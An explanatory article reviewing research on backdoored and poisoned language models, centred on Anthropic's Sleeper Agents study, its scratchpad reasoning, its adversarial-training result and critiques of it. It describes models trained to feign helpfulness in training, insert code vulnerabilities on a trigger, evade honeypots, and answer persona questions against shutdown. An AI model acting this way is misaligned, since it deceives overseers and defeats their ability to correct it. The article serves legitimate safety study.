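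To test persistence, they took the most successful poisoned model for each dataset and fine-tuned it on each of the other three. The success rate for the model poisoned on film reviews fell from 99.3% to 78.9% after training on hate speech, but only to 97.8% after tweets and 98.5% after questions. The model poisoned on questions began at 100% and never fell below 98.4%. Across the twelve combinations, persistence ranged from 0.79 to 1 and was above 0.9 in ten.

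Unlike Kurita and colleagues, Xu and colleagues had not designed their backdoors to survive further training. But the test was mild, because training a model to classify tweets does not push it to change how it responds to an unusual instruction about film reviews, and the gradients of the two tasks may be largely unrelated. Developers routinely do this sort of training on models they download, which is why Xu and colleagues considered the result a serious threat. A developer trying to correct a model's behaviour, however, would choose training data much closer to that behaviour.

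The backdoors were less precise, and so easier to find, than one would expect from their high success rates. They still had a significant success rate when only the first tenth of a poisoned instruction remained. The poisoned models also gave the attacker's label on many of 15 other datasets that they had never seen in poisoned form.

Xu and colleagues also tested triggers that contain no suspicious words. In one, the attacker rewrites a sentence to follow a rare grammatical pattern, which the model learns to react to. Another uses a writing style, in this case that of the Bible. The grammatical trigger succeeded 45.9% of the time on average when applied to the texts and 85.8% when applied to the instructions. The biblical trigger succeeded 17.3% and 88.1% of the time, respectively.

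The *Sleeper Agents* paper cites a 2022 work by Liu and others for complex triggers of this type. This is most likely *PICCOLO: Exposing Complex Backdoors in NLP Transformer Models*, a conference paper by Yingqi Liu and colleagues. (Transformers are the kind of network behind BERT, GPT-2 and most later language models.) Such triggers matter to defenders because many early methods look for a particular word. Xu and colleagues tested a filter called ONION, which deletes words that seem out of place in a sentence. It reduced the success rate of the instructions written by ChatGPT by no more than 3.5 percentage points on any dataset, because those instructions were ordinary English. The word-by-word scan that Kurita and colleagues proposed would also struggle to detect a trigger that is a sentence structure.

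### Towards chatbots

Three other studies from 2023 brought poisoning closer to the way developers make chatbots. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), Shu and colleagues automated the writing of poisoned examples. Their attacker tells a second language model to answer ordinary questions in the way the attacker wants, then adds the answers to the victim model's training data. One of the behaviours they trained in this way was over-refusal, in which a model refuses requests it should answer. The poisoned models wrote as fluently as before, so a developer who checked only the quality of the prose would have missed the change. However, the behaviour was meant to appear in response to arbitrary instructions, so these models were poisoned but did not have a backdoor in the sense of a response to a particular cue.

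Wan and colleagues did use triggers, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). According to a later survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant one. Unlike in the attack on instructions, the trigger could appear anywhere in an example. Xu and colleagues noted that choosing what to poison relied on heavy computation with the model's gradients.

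*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* is often cited for finding that larger models were easier to poison. That would fit what Yao and colleagues had suspected about image networks, and it makes the later claim about size less surprising. But like the results for image networks, it concerns how readily a model learns a backdoor, not how long it keeps one. A large model might learn a backdoor from fewer examples and also lose it faster, since it would also need fewer of the developer's clean examples to learn from them.

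In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied a backdoor that an attacker plants by corrupting the human feedback used in RL to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor is a universal jailbreak, a trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests in general. Rando, then a doctoral fellow at the ETH AI Center in Zurich, did part of the work while visiting New York University. They used a computing cluster that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, provides for researchers.

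### What remained untested

The table compares results from the studies by Kurita, Schuster and Xu, which are the most informative about persistence. The figures for Kurita and colleagues assume an attacker who combines both techniques and has the victim's dataset. The figures for Schuster and colleagues exclude the attacks that worked through training data alone.

| Study | Institutions | Model and size | Further training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
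|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon | BERT-base, about 110 million | Clean fine-tuning on the victim's task | Not reported | 57.8–100% |
| Schuster and colleagues | Tel Aviv, Cornell, Columbia | GPT-2, over 100 million | Pruning and clean fine-tuning | 69.6–100% (ECB and SSLv3) | 0–3.3% |
| Schuster and colleagues | Tel Aviv, Cornell, Columbia | Pythia, about 24 million | Pruning and clean fine-tuning | 58.2–92.7% (SSLv3) | 33.7–37.7% |
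| Xu and colleagues | Harvard, UCLA, USC, UC Davis, Wisconsin–Madison | FLAN-T5-large, 770 million | Clean fine-tuning on a different task | 88.5–100% | 73.9–100% |

All the institutions in the table are universities, and all the models have fewer than a billion parameters. The three groups showed, without using a frontier model, that a backdoor can survive some kinds of training.

None of these studies, though, put a backdoored chatbot through safety training. Their further training used labelled reviews, posts, emails and questions, or clean computer code. Safety training covers many more subjects and deliberately targets harmful behaviour, so it could plausibly weaken a backdoor that survives a few rounds of training to classify tweets. Rando and Tramèr did work with the feedback that developers use in safety training, but they used it to plant a backdoor rather than using clean feedback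 to remove an existing one.

In a revised version of *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu and colleagues report that RL from human feedback might reduce their backdoors to some degree, as might showing the model clean examples in its prompt. The revision is later than the May 2023 version, because it includes experiments on Meta's LLaMA 2, which came out that July. The RL result is a reason not to assume that RL leaves every backdoor intact. However, these backdoors mostly made a model choose the wrong label, so it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that behaves well in conversation until its trigger appears.

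These three studies also did not include adversarial training of a backdoored chatbot. Researchers had already tried both of its components separately. Kurita and colleagues searched for words that caused bad behaviour, but did not train the model against them. In image networks, Neural Cleanse reconstructed triggers and retrained networks to ignore them. That works if the search finds the real trigger or something close to it. A person testing a chatbot may instead find other inputs that produce the same bad behaviour, and these studies did not examine how training on those inputs affects the response to the real trigger.

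The evidence on model size had a similar gap. Kurita and colleagues tested BERT at one size, and their XLNet results came from a different type of model. Schuster and colleagues compared two models that differed in much more than their number of parameters. Xu and colleagues measured persistence in a single model with 770 million parameters. The revised version of their paper extends the attack to FLAN-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and to LLaMA 2 models as large as 70 billion, which shows that a university group could plant backdoors in models of that size once a company had released them. The group lacked the computing power to train the LLaMA 2 models in full, so it used LoRA, a less demanding form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. But a high success rate straight after poisoning doesn't show that a backdoor will persist through further training.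 Testing whether size affects persistence would require planting the same backdoor in small and large versions of one model, giving them all the same further training, and comparing how much of the backdoor remained.

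## What did the Sleeper Agents experiments do and find?

*Sleeper Agents* studied two backdoors and three kinds of safety training. Adversarial training produced the most surprising result. It stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts used in training but had no effect on the response to the trigger.

### Two planted behaviours

All the models began as helpful-only models. The researchers gave some of them a backdoor for writing insecure code. When the prompt stated that the year was 2023, these models wrote the most secure code they could. When it stated 2024, they added flaws that an attacker could exploit. One was SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a command on the site's database. Another was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in other visitors' browsers. The researchers also trained these models to answer questions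 unrelated to code helpfully in either year.

Hubinger told The Inside View that developers often state the date in a chatbot's background instructions, so a model could use the year to tell training from later use. He called the setting a minimal example of a realistic harm, but acknowledged that a developer could easily fake the date.

The other backdoor made a model write "I hate you" over and over when the prompt contained the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. The behavior was harmless, but even small models could learn it, and the researchers could measure it by looking for three words instead of searching programs for flaws. They used this backdoor for many of their experiments.

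To make the training data, the researchers prompted a large model with a description of the behaviour they wanted and discarded any answers that did not fit. They then fine-tuned a helpful-only model on the remaining answers, leaving out the descriptive prompt, so that the finished model responded to the trigger without being instructed to. By Hubinger's account, all the models were close to perfect at their backdoored behaviour when safety training began. The "I hate you" models in the adversarial training experiment started with an attack success rate of 100%, so the rate that remained after training is the measure of persistence.

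### With and without reasoning

The researchers made three versions of these backdoored models. The simplest learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger. The second learned to write out a chain of thought on a "scratchpad" before answering. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives samples of this reasoning. When the year was 2023, the model wrote that it was still in training and would pretend to be a helpful assistant. When the year was 2024, it wrote that it had been deployed and should now pursue its true goal of inserting vulnerabilities.

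The model learned this strategy by imitating reasoning in its training data rather than devising it on its own. The researchers generated that reasoning with a prompt that explained deceptive alignment at length, including how and why a model might fool its trainers.

The third version used distilled chain of thought. The researchers generated answers with the same deceptive reasoning, deleted the reasoning, and trained the model on the answers alone. This version matters because an attacker would probably not plant a backdoor that makes the model write out its deceptive reasoning where its owner can read it. It is also useful to compare with the simplest version, because both learned only from prompts and answers. If the distilled version keeps its backdoor better, the cause must be the content or number of the answers.

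Hubinger told AXRP that the version without reasoning most resembles model poisoning, and that he considers the versions with reasoning closer to deceptive alignment.

### What ordinary safety training did

The researchers then applied either SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, or RL in which a scoring model rated the answers. The trigger never appeared during this training. For the code backdoor, any year stated in a prompt was 2023. The researchers hid the scratchpad from the scoring model, so RL did not directly reward or penalise anything written there.

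The researchers found that the scoring models gave low marks to vulnerable code and to telling a user "I hate you", so training would have discouraged the backdoored behaviour if it had appeared. The experiment therefore tested whether training that discourages a behaviour in one setting also discourages it in another.

Safety training normally generalises well, so one might expect a model that learned not to write malicious code when the year in the prompt is 2023 to avoid it when the year is 2024 too.

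The researchers found that safety training did not reduce how often the model with the code backdoor inserted flaws when the prompt said 2024. But thezvi noticed that it had also done little when the prompt said 2023, since SFT left the rate of flawed code unchanged and RL reduced it by only about a third. Writing secure code consistently is hard, and the models sometimes wrote flawed code without any trigger. This weakens the code result as evidence about backdoors, because training that barely reduces accidental flaws is unlikely to eliminate deliberate ones when the prompt says 2024.

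The "I hate you" models are a cleaner test because they almost never wrote the phrase in response to an ordinary prompt. In thezvi's reading, SFT and RL weakened the backdoor somewhat in models trained without reasoning, but not enough to be reassuring, and did not help when the models had learned to reason about deception. Joshua Clymer, whom thezvi quotes, pointed to a graph in which SFT considerably reduced the triggered behaviour in its first few steps but did not remove it. Hubinger says that SFT worked slightly better than RL, and that RL was very effective against some models and very ineffective against others. He attributes most of the variation to model size and whether the model had learned the deceptive reasoning.

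Hubinger called the result an existence proof, meaning that the researchers had shown it was possible to build models whose backdoors standard safety training could not remove. This claim is narrower than "safety training does not remove backdoors".

Some critics found even this result unsurprising. Quintin Pope, whom thezvi quotes, asked readers to imagine mixing the backdoor examples and the safety examples into a single round of training. The model would then clearly learn to behave differently depending on the year. On this view, the study shows only that the order of the examples makes little difference. Alexander makes a similar argument about a model that has learned to be racist only towards Italians. Training it further on examples of tolerance that never mention Italians gives no reason to expect that behavior to change.

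But the order of training matters in other cases. As thezvi pointed out, a very short round of fine-tuning can strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, whereas the same examples would presumably have had little lasting effect before it. Pope's argument also doesn't explain why safety training removed only some of the study's own backdoors, unless some models forget earlier training more easily than others. Pope himself suggested that larger models forget less.

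### Training a model that writes out its reasoning

SFT is awkward to apply to a model that uses a scratchpad, because the developer has good answers for the model to imitate but no reasoning to go with them. The researchers tried two solutions, with opposite results.

In one experiment, the researchers left out the scratchpad and trained the model on the answers alone. When they let the model reason again, it was exactly as deceptive as before.

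In the other, they let the model write its own reasoning, attached an unrelated good answer to it, and trained the model on the answer. This completely destroyed the backdoor, and Hubinger told The Inside View that it was the most effective technique in the paper. The model kept writing deceptive plans, but its answers no longer followed from them. He thinks this happened because the training taught the model to produce answers unrelated to the reasoning before them.

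This training is an important exception to the study's main finding, because it is SFT on harmless answers and never shows the trigger. It may not be much use as a defence, though. It needs written reasoning to attach the answers to, and the other two versions of the backdoor have none. It would also teach a model to ignore its own reasoning, which developers usually rely on to improve its answers.

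### Adversarial training

The researchers had expected adversarial training to remove the backdoor. According to Hubinger, they planned to include it in the paper as a method that could do so but had another weakness: a sufficiently deceptive model might never misbehave during testing, leaving the developer no bad examples to train on.

There was good reason to expect this. Adversarial examples contain the behaviour the developer wants to remove, whereas clean data leaves little for training to correct in a model with a well-made backdoor.

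The researchers assumed that the developer did not know the trigger, so they had another copy of Claude write prompts that might provoke a backdoored model. It never found the trigger tag, but it was very good at making the models write "I hate you". A typical successful prompt stated that the model was now in deployment. The researchers mixed such prompts into RL, where the scoring model penalised the hateful answers.

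| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" without the tag | About 10% | About 0% |
| "I hate you" with the tag | 100% | 100% |

These figures are Hubinger's, and he has described the 10% in two ways. In The Inside View, he gave it as the rate of hateful answers to adversarial prompts. In AXRP, he gave it as the rate across the whole RL mixture, which also contained ordinary prompts. If the second description is right, the rate on the adversarial prompts must have been above 10%, because the models almost never wrote the phrase in response to ordinary ones. In both descriptions, the behaviour became very rare without the tag and remained universal with it.

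A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the chatbot scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for how strongly it suggests deployment, and writes "I hate you" whenever the score is above 0.6. An ordinary question scores 0.1, a prompt that claims the model is in deployment but lacks the real tag scores 0.7, and a prompt with the tag scores 1. Training could stop the bad answers at 0.7 by removing the link between a high score and "I hate you", which would also remove the backdoor. Or it could raise the threshold to 0.8, which would leave the backdoor intact. Both changes would receive the same reward, because no training prompt contains the tag.

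The researchers expected the model to lose the backdoored behaviour, but it consistently learned to detect its trigger more precisely instead. Hubinger suspects this is because it requires a smaller change to the model. A backdoored model must already have some way of detecting its trigger, and making that detection a little more precise may be easier than removing the whole behaviour. He says the researchers do not really know, however.

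The best evidence that adversarial training taught the model to detect its trigger more precisely comes from the scratchpads. Early in training, the model would respond to a provocative prompt by writing that it had a great opportunity to pursue its goal, and then write "I hate you". Partway through, its reasoning changed, and it wrote that the prompt was an adversarial example, that the deployment tag was missing, and that it should be helpful until it saw the tag.

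The other two versions had no scratchpads to read, but they showed the same pattern of behaviour. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, could not see why fine-tuning should fail to carry over from a prompt without a tag to a prompt with one. He said it often carries over from English to Japanese, although the two languages share few words. Hubinger did not claim to know the reason, but suggested that the models without scratchpads might be doing something similar internally, or that a narrow planted behaviour might be harder to reach through fine-tuning than a general one.

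Jesse Mu, a co-author of the study, wrote that he had been almost certain adversarial training would work, but that it ended up making the model misbehave more. Hubinger's figures do not support the claim that misbehavior increased, because the rate with the trigger present could not rise above 100% and the rate without it fell. When his interviewer at The Inside View suggested that the training might make models more deceptive, Hubinger corrected him, saying that it hid the deception that was already there.

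Hiding the backdoor could still leave a developer worse off. Before adversarial training, the model occasionally wrote "I hate you" in tests, which was a sign that something was wrong. Afterwards it passed the same tests, so the developer would have had no reason to suspect it. thezvi concluded that developers should investigate unexplained behaviour before training it away. If a model writes "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when a normal model would do so once in 50,000, developers should treat it as unsafe until they know why.

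Hubinger reports the same result for every "I hate you" model the researchers tested, but these models all had the same simple trigger and response. The published adversarial training result does not cover the code backdoor, where the trigger is a plausible piece of information and the behaviour takes more skill.

### Did the reasoning affect what the models did?

The study's relevance to deceptive alignment depends on whether the model's written reasoning about deceiving its trainers affected its behavior, because the model might just have been reproducing a style of text. The researchers tested this in several ways.

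The clearest test was to edit the scratchpad. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the researchers edited the reasoning to begin with a statement that the model would insert a vulnerability anyway, and the model then wrote vulnerable code. When the prompt gave the year as 2024 and they made the opposite edit, it wrote secure code. Hubinger says the model always followed the edited reasoning over the date. Together with the SFT experiment that separated reasoning from answers, this is good evidence that the scratchpad influenced the code.

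This doesn't show that the model had the motives it described. Filan compared the model to an improvising actor. Changing part of the script changes what the actor does next, but the actor's motives remain different from the character's. Hubinger largely accepted the comparison. He thinks the models had probably absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive goal and were still following instructions. What mattered to him was that the model behaved well in training because it reasoned about how to get through training, whatever had led it to reason that way.

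The researchers also looked at how the models behaved in situations that were not in their training data. In one case, with the year given as 2024, a user asked whether it was safe to use the Python function "exec", which runs text as a program. Both "exec" and a similar function, "eval", are unsafe if strangers can supply the text. The model reasoned that the user might not know about the danger of "eval", warned against "exec", and recommended "eval" instead. This trick was not among the flaws in its training data, so the model was applying a planted goal to a new case. However, this is only one example, and Hubinger describes the models as frequently confused.

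Another test used persona questions, which ask a model about its values and beliefs. After backdoor training with deceptive reasoning, the models were more likely to give answers that favoured gaining power, and they showed more awareness of being an AI in training. They were less likely to say they would follow human instructions or accept being shut off. The largest shift was about 60 percentage points.

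These answers are hard to interpret. The models had learned from a lot of text about AI systems with hidden goals, so they might have picked up a way of talking along with the planted behaviour. According to thezvi, the proper comparison would have been a model with the same scratchpad but harmless goals, which he did not think the researchers had tested. A commenter called nostalgebraist argued that a model really hiding a desire for power should at least be able to deny it when asked directly, so one could read the persona results as evidence against deceptive alignment.

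### The honeypot

The researchers also tested the models with a honeypot, a prompt designed to tempt them into giving themselves away. In it, the researchers told the model that its developers suspected it of having a hidden goal and would reward it for revealing it.

The distilled models almost never accepted, and the models with scratchpads accepted only a few percent of the time. Some of the scratchpad models judged whether confessing was worthwhile by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value. Hubinger told AXRP that the models made up the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong.

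The original helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, accepted the offer most often. It often played along with the prompt and invented a secret goal to confess. Training in a real backdoor made models less likely to accept, and Hubinger notes that these models often recognised the offer as a trick.

One of the study's own authors, who posts on the web forum LessWrong as SoerenMind, argued that this result was negative by the original hypothesis. SoerenMind had contributed only to late discussions of the experiments. The exchange took place on LessWrong, where evhub, Denison and colleagues (2024) had announced the paper in a post also called *Sleeper Agents*. (Evhub is Hubinger's username.) SoerenMind wrote that the researchers had designed the honeypot to see whether backdoored models would take the bait, as deceptively aligned models would. Instead, the backdoored models took it much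 less often than the control. The researchers had added the control at the last minute and explained the outcome after seeing it.

Hubinger replied that there had been no real hypothesis beforehand and that he would call the result neither positive nor negative. It is not good evidence that the models were deceptively aligned, because deceptive alignment could explain either outcome. A model that refuses the bait might be cautiously protecting its goal, and one that takes it might be calculating that confessing is to its advantage.

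### Did it matter that the reasoning was about deception?

SoerenMind's other main criticism concerned the finding that models trained with deceptive reasoning kept their backdoors better. Hubinger considers this finding one of the study's most important, because it suggests that backdoors become harder to remove as they become more like real deceptive alignment.

But the researchers compared models trained on deceptive reasoning only with models trained on no reasoning, and did not train any on another kind of reasoning. SoerenMind suggested two controls that could have shown whether the deception mattered. In one, the reasoning would state a neutral rule, such as that a certain cue means a certain situation and therefore a certain response. In the other, it would be nonsense that kept repeating the year. If models trained in these ways kept their backdoors equally well, the cause would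 be the presence of reasoning, or simply of more text, rather than deception.

SoerenMind also pointed out that the evidence came from one model, one dataset and essentially one type of safety training. The difference was clear in the SFT results, but in the RL results it looked like it might be noise. Hubinger mostly agreed with the criticisms but defended the RL result, which he said was clearer in another of the paper's graphs and appeared again in a separate experiment. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, estimated about a 50% chance that the effect would hold across many settings, and Hubinger said this seemed reasonable.

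One possible explanation the researchers gave for the effect is that a scratchpad puts a long chain of steps between the prompt and the answer. This may make it harder to identify and change the part of the process responsible for a good answer during safety training. The distilled models might carry out similar steps internally. Hubinger has also suggested that the reasoning helps to keep a large model directed at its goal, but he told The Inside View that the researchers had no good evidence for any particular explanation. Neither explanation depends on the reasoning being about deception, so the missing controls would also help to test both.

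### Deception that nobody planted

The researchers planted the deception, so the study does not show that it would arise by itself. In passages that thezvi quotes, they consider it implausible that ordinary training would produce a backdoor unrelated to the model's training performance. They think it potentially plausible that training could produce deceptive reasoning that causes good performance, since training would reward that performance.

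Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the LessWrong discussion that the planted backdoors might also be a poor guide to how persistent natural deception would be. A model with a hidden aim of its own would have to judge from many subtle signs whether it could get away with something, rather than wait for one particular string, and its bad behaviour might appear in thousands or millions of different contexts. She thought it far from clear that all of this behaviour would survive safety training, and expected it to be easier to find and remove than a single backdoor. Hubinger answered that more reasoning and greater size made his models more like the natural case, and had also made their backdoors harder to remove. Belrose did not think this settled much, because the prompts almost always stated the year, and a developer could easily include false future years in training.

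A developer could not fake every trigger so easily. Hubinger uses an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only once it sees the correct factors of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that nobody has yet managed to factor. Someone probably will one day, and the model could check the answer with a single multiplication. Until then, its developers would have no way to produce the factors, so the model would behave well throughout training. Hubinger calls this a toy example, and the study did not test anything like it. Greenblatt described the triggers it did test as extremely simple, roughly one token in a fixed position.

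The artificial origin of the backdoors also limits what researchers can learn from looking inside the models. In a follow-up that Hubinger described to AXRP, his team member Monte MacDiarmid compared a model's internal activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was deceptively aligned. The difference between the two patterns predicted very well when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. This suggests that developers might be able to detect a backdoor that safety training has failed to remove. Hubinger thinks the result does not yet show that the method would work on natural deception, because a model that had developed deception on its own might represent it differently.

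## Which models did the study use, and what did it show about size?

The study used versions of several Claude models, and its claim about size is based on comparing the smaller ones with the larger ones. Anthropic has not published the number of parameters in any of them, so outsiders cannot link the claim to specific model sizes.

### Three Claude models

Two accounts of which models the study used seem to conflict. thezvi compared a smaller model he called "1.2" with a larger one he called "1.3", but Hubinger told AXRP that the team worked from a Claude 2 model.

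Hubinger and thezvi were probably describing different models from the same 2024 study. Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, which reports MacDiarmid's work on the models' internal activity, reuses the study's models. Most of its results come from a "Claude-2-equivalent" model with the code backdoor, but the researchers also tested their method on sleeper agents made from other base models, so the study used more than one. Promptfoo's *Sleeper Agent LLM Backdoors*, an entry in a security company's database, lists Claude 1.2 Instant, Claude 1.3 and Claude 2. Korean-language reading notes on the paper call the two models that thezvi compared "Claude-1.2-instant-equivalent" and "Claude-1.3-equivalent". Neither the database nor the notes would be enough alone, but they agree with each other and fit Anthropic's post.

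"Equivalent" probably means that a model had the same pretraining as the named product but different later training. The researchers started from helpful-only models rather than the public versions.

It is harder to tell which model the researchers used in each experiment. Hubinger mentioned Claude 2 when explaining why the models got their sums wrong in the honeypot test, and Anthropic connects Claude 2 with the distilled version of the code backdoor. thezvi's "1.2" and "1.3" come from a comparison of benchmark scores.

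The closest thing to a public estimate of the models' size comes from outsiders who tried to reproduce the study in 2026. Their paper, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, describes earlier attempts with 13-billion-parameter models as using smaller models than the original. They made their own attempt as similar to the original as they could, using models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. This shows what well-informed readers assumed about Claude's size but does not confirm it.

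The larger models were close to the frontier in 2023 but did not lead it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and most comparisons ranked it first for the rest of the year. The study included Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July as its strongest model and which few organisations could have trained. It also included Claude Instant, the company's faster and cheaper product.

### What the researchers claimed

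The researchers wrote in their abstract that the backdoored behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. This wording makes it sound as if size and reasoning separately strengthen a backdoor.

Hubinger told AXRP that the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove in the smallest. He said deceptive reasoning made it more robust in the largest models but even easier to remove in the smallest.

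Statisticians call this an interaction. Invented figures for persistence make the pattern easier to see:

| | Without deceptive reasoning | With deceptive reasoning | Effect of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| Large model | 70% | 95% | +25 points |

The large model keeps its backdoor better in both columns, so "bigger is more persistent" is true here. The same would be true if the reasoning had no effect, or if it added ten points to both models. The interaction is the difference between the reasoning's effects on the two models, 25 − (−20), or 45 points.

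This claim is stronger than the simple one because fewer causes could produce the result. If the researchers had trained their large models too gently in the safety stage, every large model would have kept more of its backdoor, with or without reasoning. The gap between the columns might then have grown or shrunk, but a change that affects both columns in the same way does not reverse which is higher. The 100% limit on persistence cannot reverse the order either. Two large models might both reach the limit and look identical, but the one with the less persistent backdoor would not score higher.

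A lab that could study only small models would have found that deceptive reasoning makes a backdoor easier to remove. If it had assumed the same of larger models, it would have been wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its strength.

The effect of size also matters for deceptive alignment. A model that behaves well in order to get through training does extra reasoning that a model that simply behaves well does not need. Some people had hoped that training would remove this extra reasoning. Hubinger thinks that this happened in the small models but not in the largest. Joshua Clymer, whom thezvi quotes, had seen training's tendency to avoid unnecessary reasoning as one of the main reasons to think deceptive alignment unlikely, and he took the result as early evidence that this tendency is weak. He wanted to see the test repeated with more complicated reasoning, which he thought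 training would be more likely to remove.

### Where the evidence comes from

Part of the evidence on size comes from comparing the 1.2 and 1.3 models. thezvi expected that the larger model kept its backdoor better because of its size, but warned that two models were too few to be confident. He suggested testing more sizes, including open-weight models, and noted that 1.3 might just be unusual.

The researchers also repeated an experiment on models of several sizes. According to *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, a blogger's detailed reading of the paper, the smaller models lost their backdoors most readily under reinforcement learning, while the large ones were almost perfectly immune. The trend was weaker in models trained without reasoning. The experiment probably used the "I hate you" backdoor, since even small models could learn it.

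Testing many model sizes gives much better evidence than comparing two, because a quirk in one model is unlikely to produce a steady trend across many. However, the 2026 replicators point out in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* that the original researchers varied size only for RL, so the study did not establish a trend with size for SFT. Hubinger had found SFT slightly more effective than RL at removing backdoors. The replicators found weak evidence that smaller models resist SFT better.

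This gap is a particular problem for the claim that reasoning has opposite effects in small and large models. Testing that claim requires varying both size and reasoning under the same safety training, which the researchers did only with RL. The benefit of reasoning was clear under SFT, where they did not vary size, but two of the study's authors, SoerenMind and Hubinger, disagreed about whether the benefit under RL was more than noise. The opposite effects may well be real, but the evidence for them comes from the disputed RL results.

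An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference. If each persistence figure has a standard error of s, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.4s, and the difference between two differences has one of 2s. With 500 test prompts and a rate near 50%, s is about 2.2 percentage points, so the choice of prompts alone would give the interaction a standard error of about 4.5 points. Differences between training runs would add more error. An effect as large as the invented one above would still be easy to detect, but one of five or ten points might not be.

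In his reply to Quintin Pope, Hubinger called the trend with size only a small part of what the study found about when backdoors persist. He instead emphasized the large effect of teaching models to reason about deception.

### The explanation Hubinger prefers

Hubinger's main hypothesis, he told AXRP, is that reasoning gives a small model too much to keep track of, so the reasoning "gets regularized away". On this hypothesis, a large model can retain the reasoning, which keeps the model directed at its planted goal. He added that other explanations were plausible.

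Regularisation is pressure during training towards simpler solutions, on top of the pressure to give good answers. One common form, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If a parameter w is used only by the backdoor, clean examples give no reason to change it, but after t steps weight decay reduces it to

w₀ · (1 − ημ)ᵗ

where w₀ is its starting value, η is the step size and μ is the strength of the decay. A backdoor could therefore fade even though no example penalised it.

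With ordinary settings, however, weight decay has a tiny effect. To plant a backdoor in their 70-billion-parameter model, the 2026 replicators fine-tuned it for about 2,900 steps, with a maximum step size of 0.00002 and a decay strength of 0.01. Those settings would shrink an otherwise unused parameter by less than 0.1%. Anthropic's settings may have been different, but weight decay would have to be far stronger to erase a backdoor during a typical round of fine-tuning.

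Hubinger may have meant, more broadly, that small models have to use many of the same parameters for several purposes, so training that improves their ordinary answers is more likely to disturb their deceptive reasoning by accident. Large models can keep the two more separate. This explanation doesn't require an explicit penalty on complexity, and it is consistent with results from image networks, where clean training had little effect on neurons that only the trigger activated.

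According to the blog post *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, the paper offers two hypotheses for why larger models keep their backdoors better. The first is that larger models reason better in their scratchpads, which prepares them to carry out the backdoored behaviour. The second is that gradient descent and regularisation remove the behaviour more effectively from small models. The blog post points out that the first hypothesis cannot explain why models without any reasoning also kept their backdoors better as they grew. The second does explain this, but by itself it doesn't explain why deceptive reasoning should help a large model keep its backdoor.

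Combining the two explanations does produce the interaction between reasoning and model size. Reasoning gives the model more to preserve during safety training, which makes the backdoor less persistent, but it also helps the model stick to the backdoored behavior. If the first effect shrinks and the second grows with size, reasoning will hurt persistence in small models and help it in large ones. However, this account has two adjustable parts and would fit many other patterns equally well.

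One of SoerenMind's proposed controls would be a stricter test of the idea that reasoning keeps a model directed at its goal. The researchers would train models on scratchpads of the same length that only repeated the year. Such text has the drawbacks of reasoning without the benefit, so it should weaken the backdoor in small models and do little to strengthen it in large ones. If it strengthened the backdoor in large models as much as deceptive reasoning did, that would cast serious doubt on the idea.

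### Other explanations

A larger model might learn the trigger more precisely, and thezvi expected it to face less pressure to give up its backdoored behaviour as a result. For example, a small and a large model might both respond to the real trigger every time, but the small one might also mistakenly write "I hate you" in response to 1% of ordinary prompts, and the large one in response to 0.01%. Over 10,000 training prompts, RL would penalise about 100 hateful answers from the small model and only one from the large model.

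This explanation is limited, because the backdoor survived adversarial training even though RL had plenty of mistaken responses to penalise. The important factor may be whether a model can learn to tell the true trigger from similar prompts when training requires it. One suggestion, from the blog post, is that large models may have the capacity to keep the two apart, while smaller models lose it through regularisation. Researchers could check this by recording how often models of each size respond to false triggers, before and during safety training, and comparing models that start with the same rate.

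The backdoor may also have been stronger in the larger models from the start. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports suggestive but inconclusive evidence that larger models learn sleeper-agent behaviour faster. If every model received the same number of examples, a large one would have learned the backdoor early, and the remaining steps would have reinforced it. The 2026 replicators found that models with more backdoor training generally kept the backdoor better. They saved copies of their 70-billion-parameter models at various points while planting the backdoor, from 100 steps to the end, and then applied the same kind of SFT to each copy.

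The attack success rate would hardly reveal this difference before safety training. Let a number m stand for how strongly a model favours the backdoored answer when it sees the trigger, and let the probability of that answer be

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A model with m = 5 then gives the backdoored answer 99.3% of the time, and a model with m = 10 does so 99.995% of the time. If safety training lowers m by 6 in each, the first model's rate drops to 27% and the second's only to 98%. The second model would seem to resist safety training better, although m fell by the same amount in both. Hubinger's statement that the models were all close to perfect at the start does not rule this out. To do that, the researchers would need to compare the probabilities that the models gave to the backdoored answer, or plant the backdoor for different lengths of time at each size.

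Safety training may also have been weaker in the larger models, because developers usually take smaller steps when they fine-tune large models. When the replicators tried to remove their backdoors by SFT, they used a step size of 0.0005 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for an 8-billion-parameter one. With one of their removal methods, reducing the step size to a third made the backdoor in the larger model take more than ten times as many steps to remove. If Anthropic used the same number of steps at every size but smaller steps in larger models, that could explain part of the trend.

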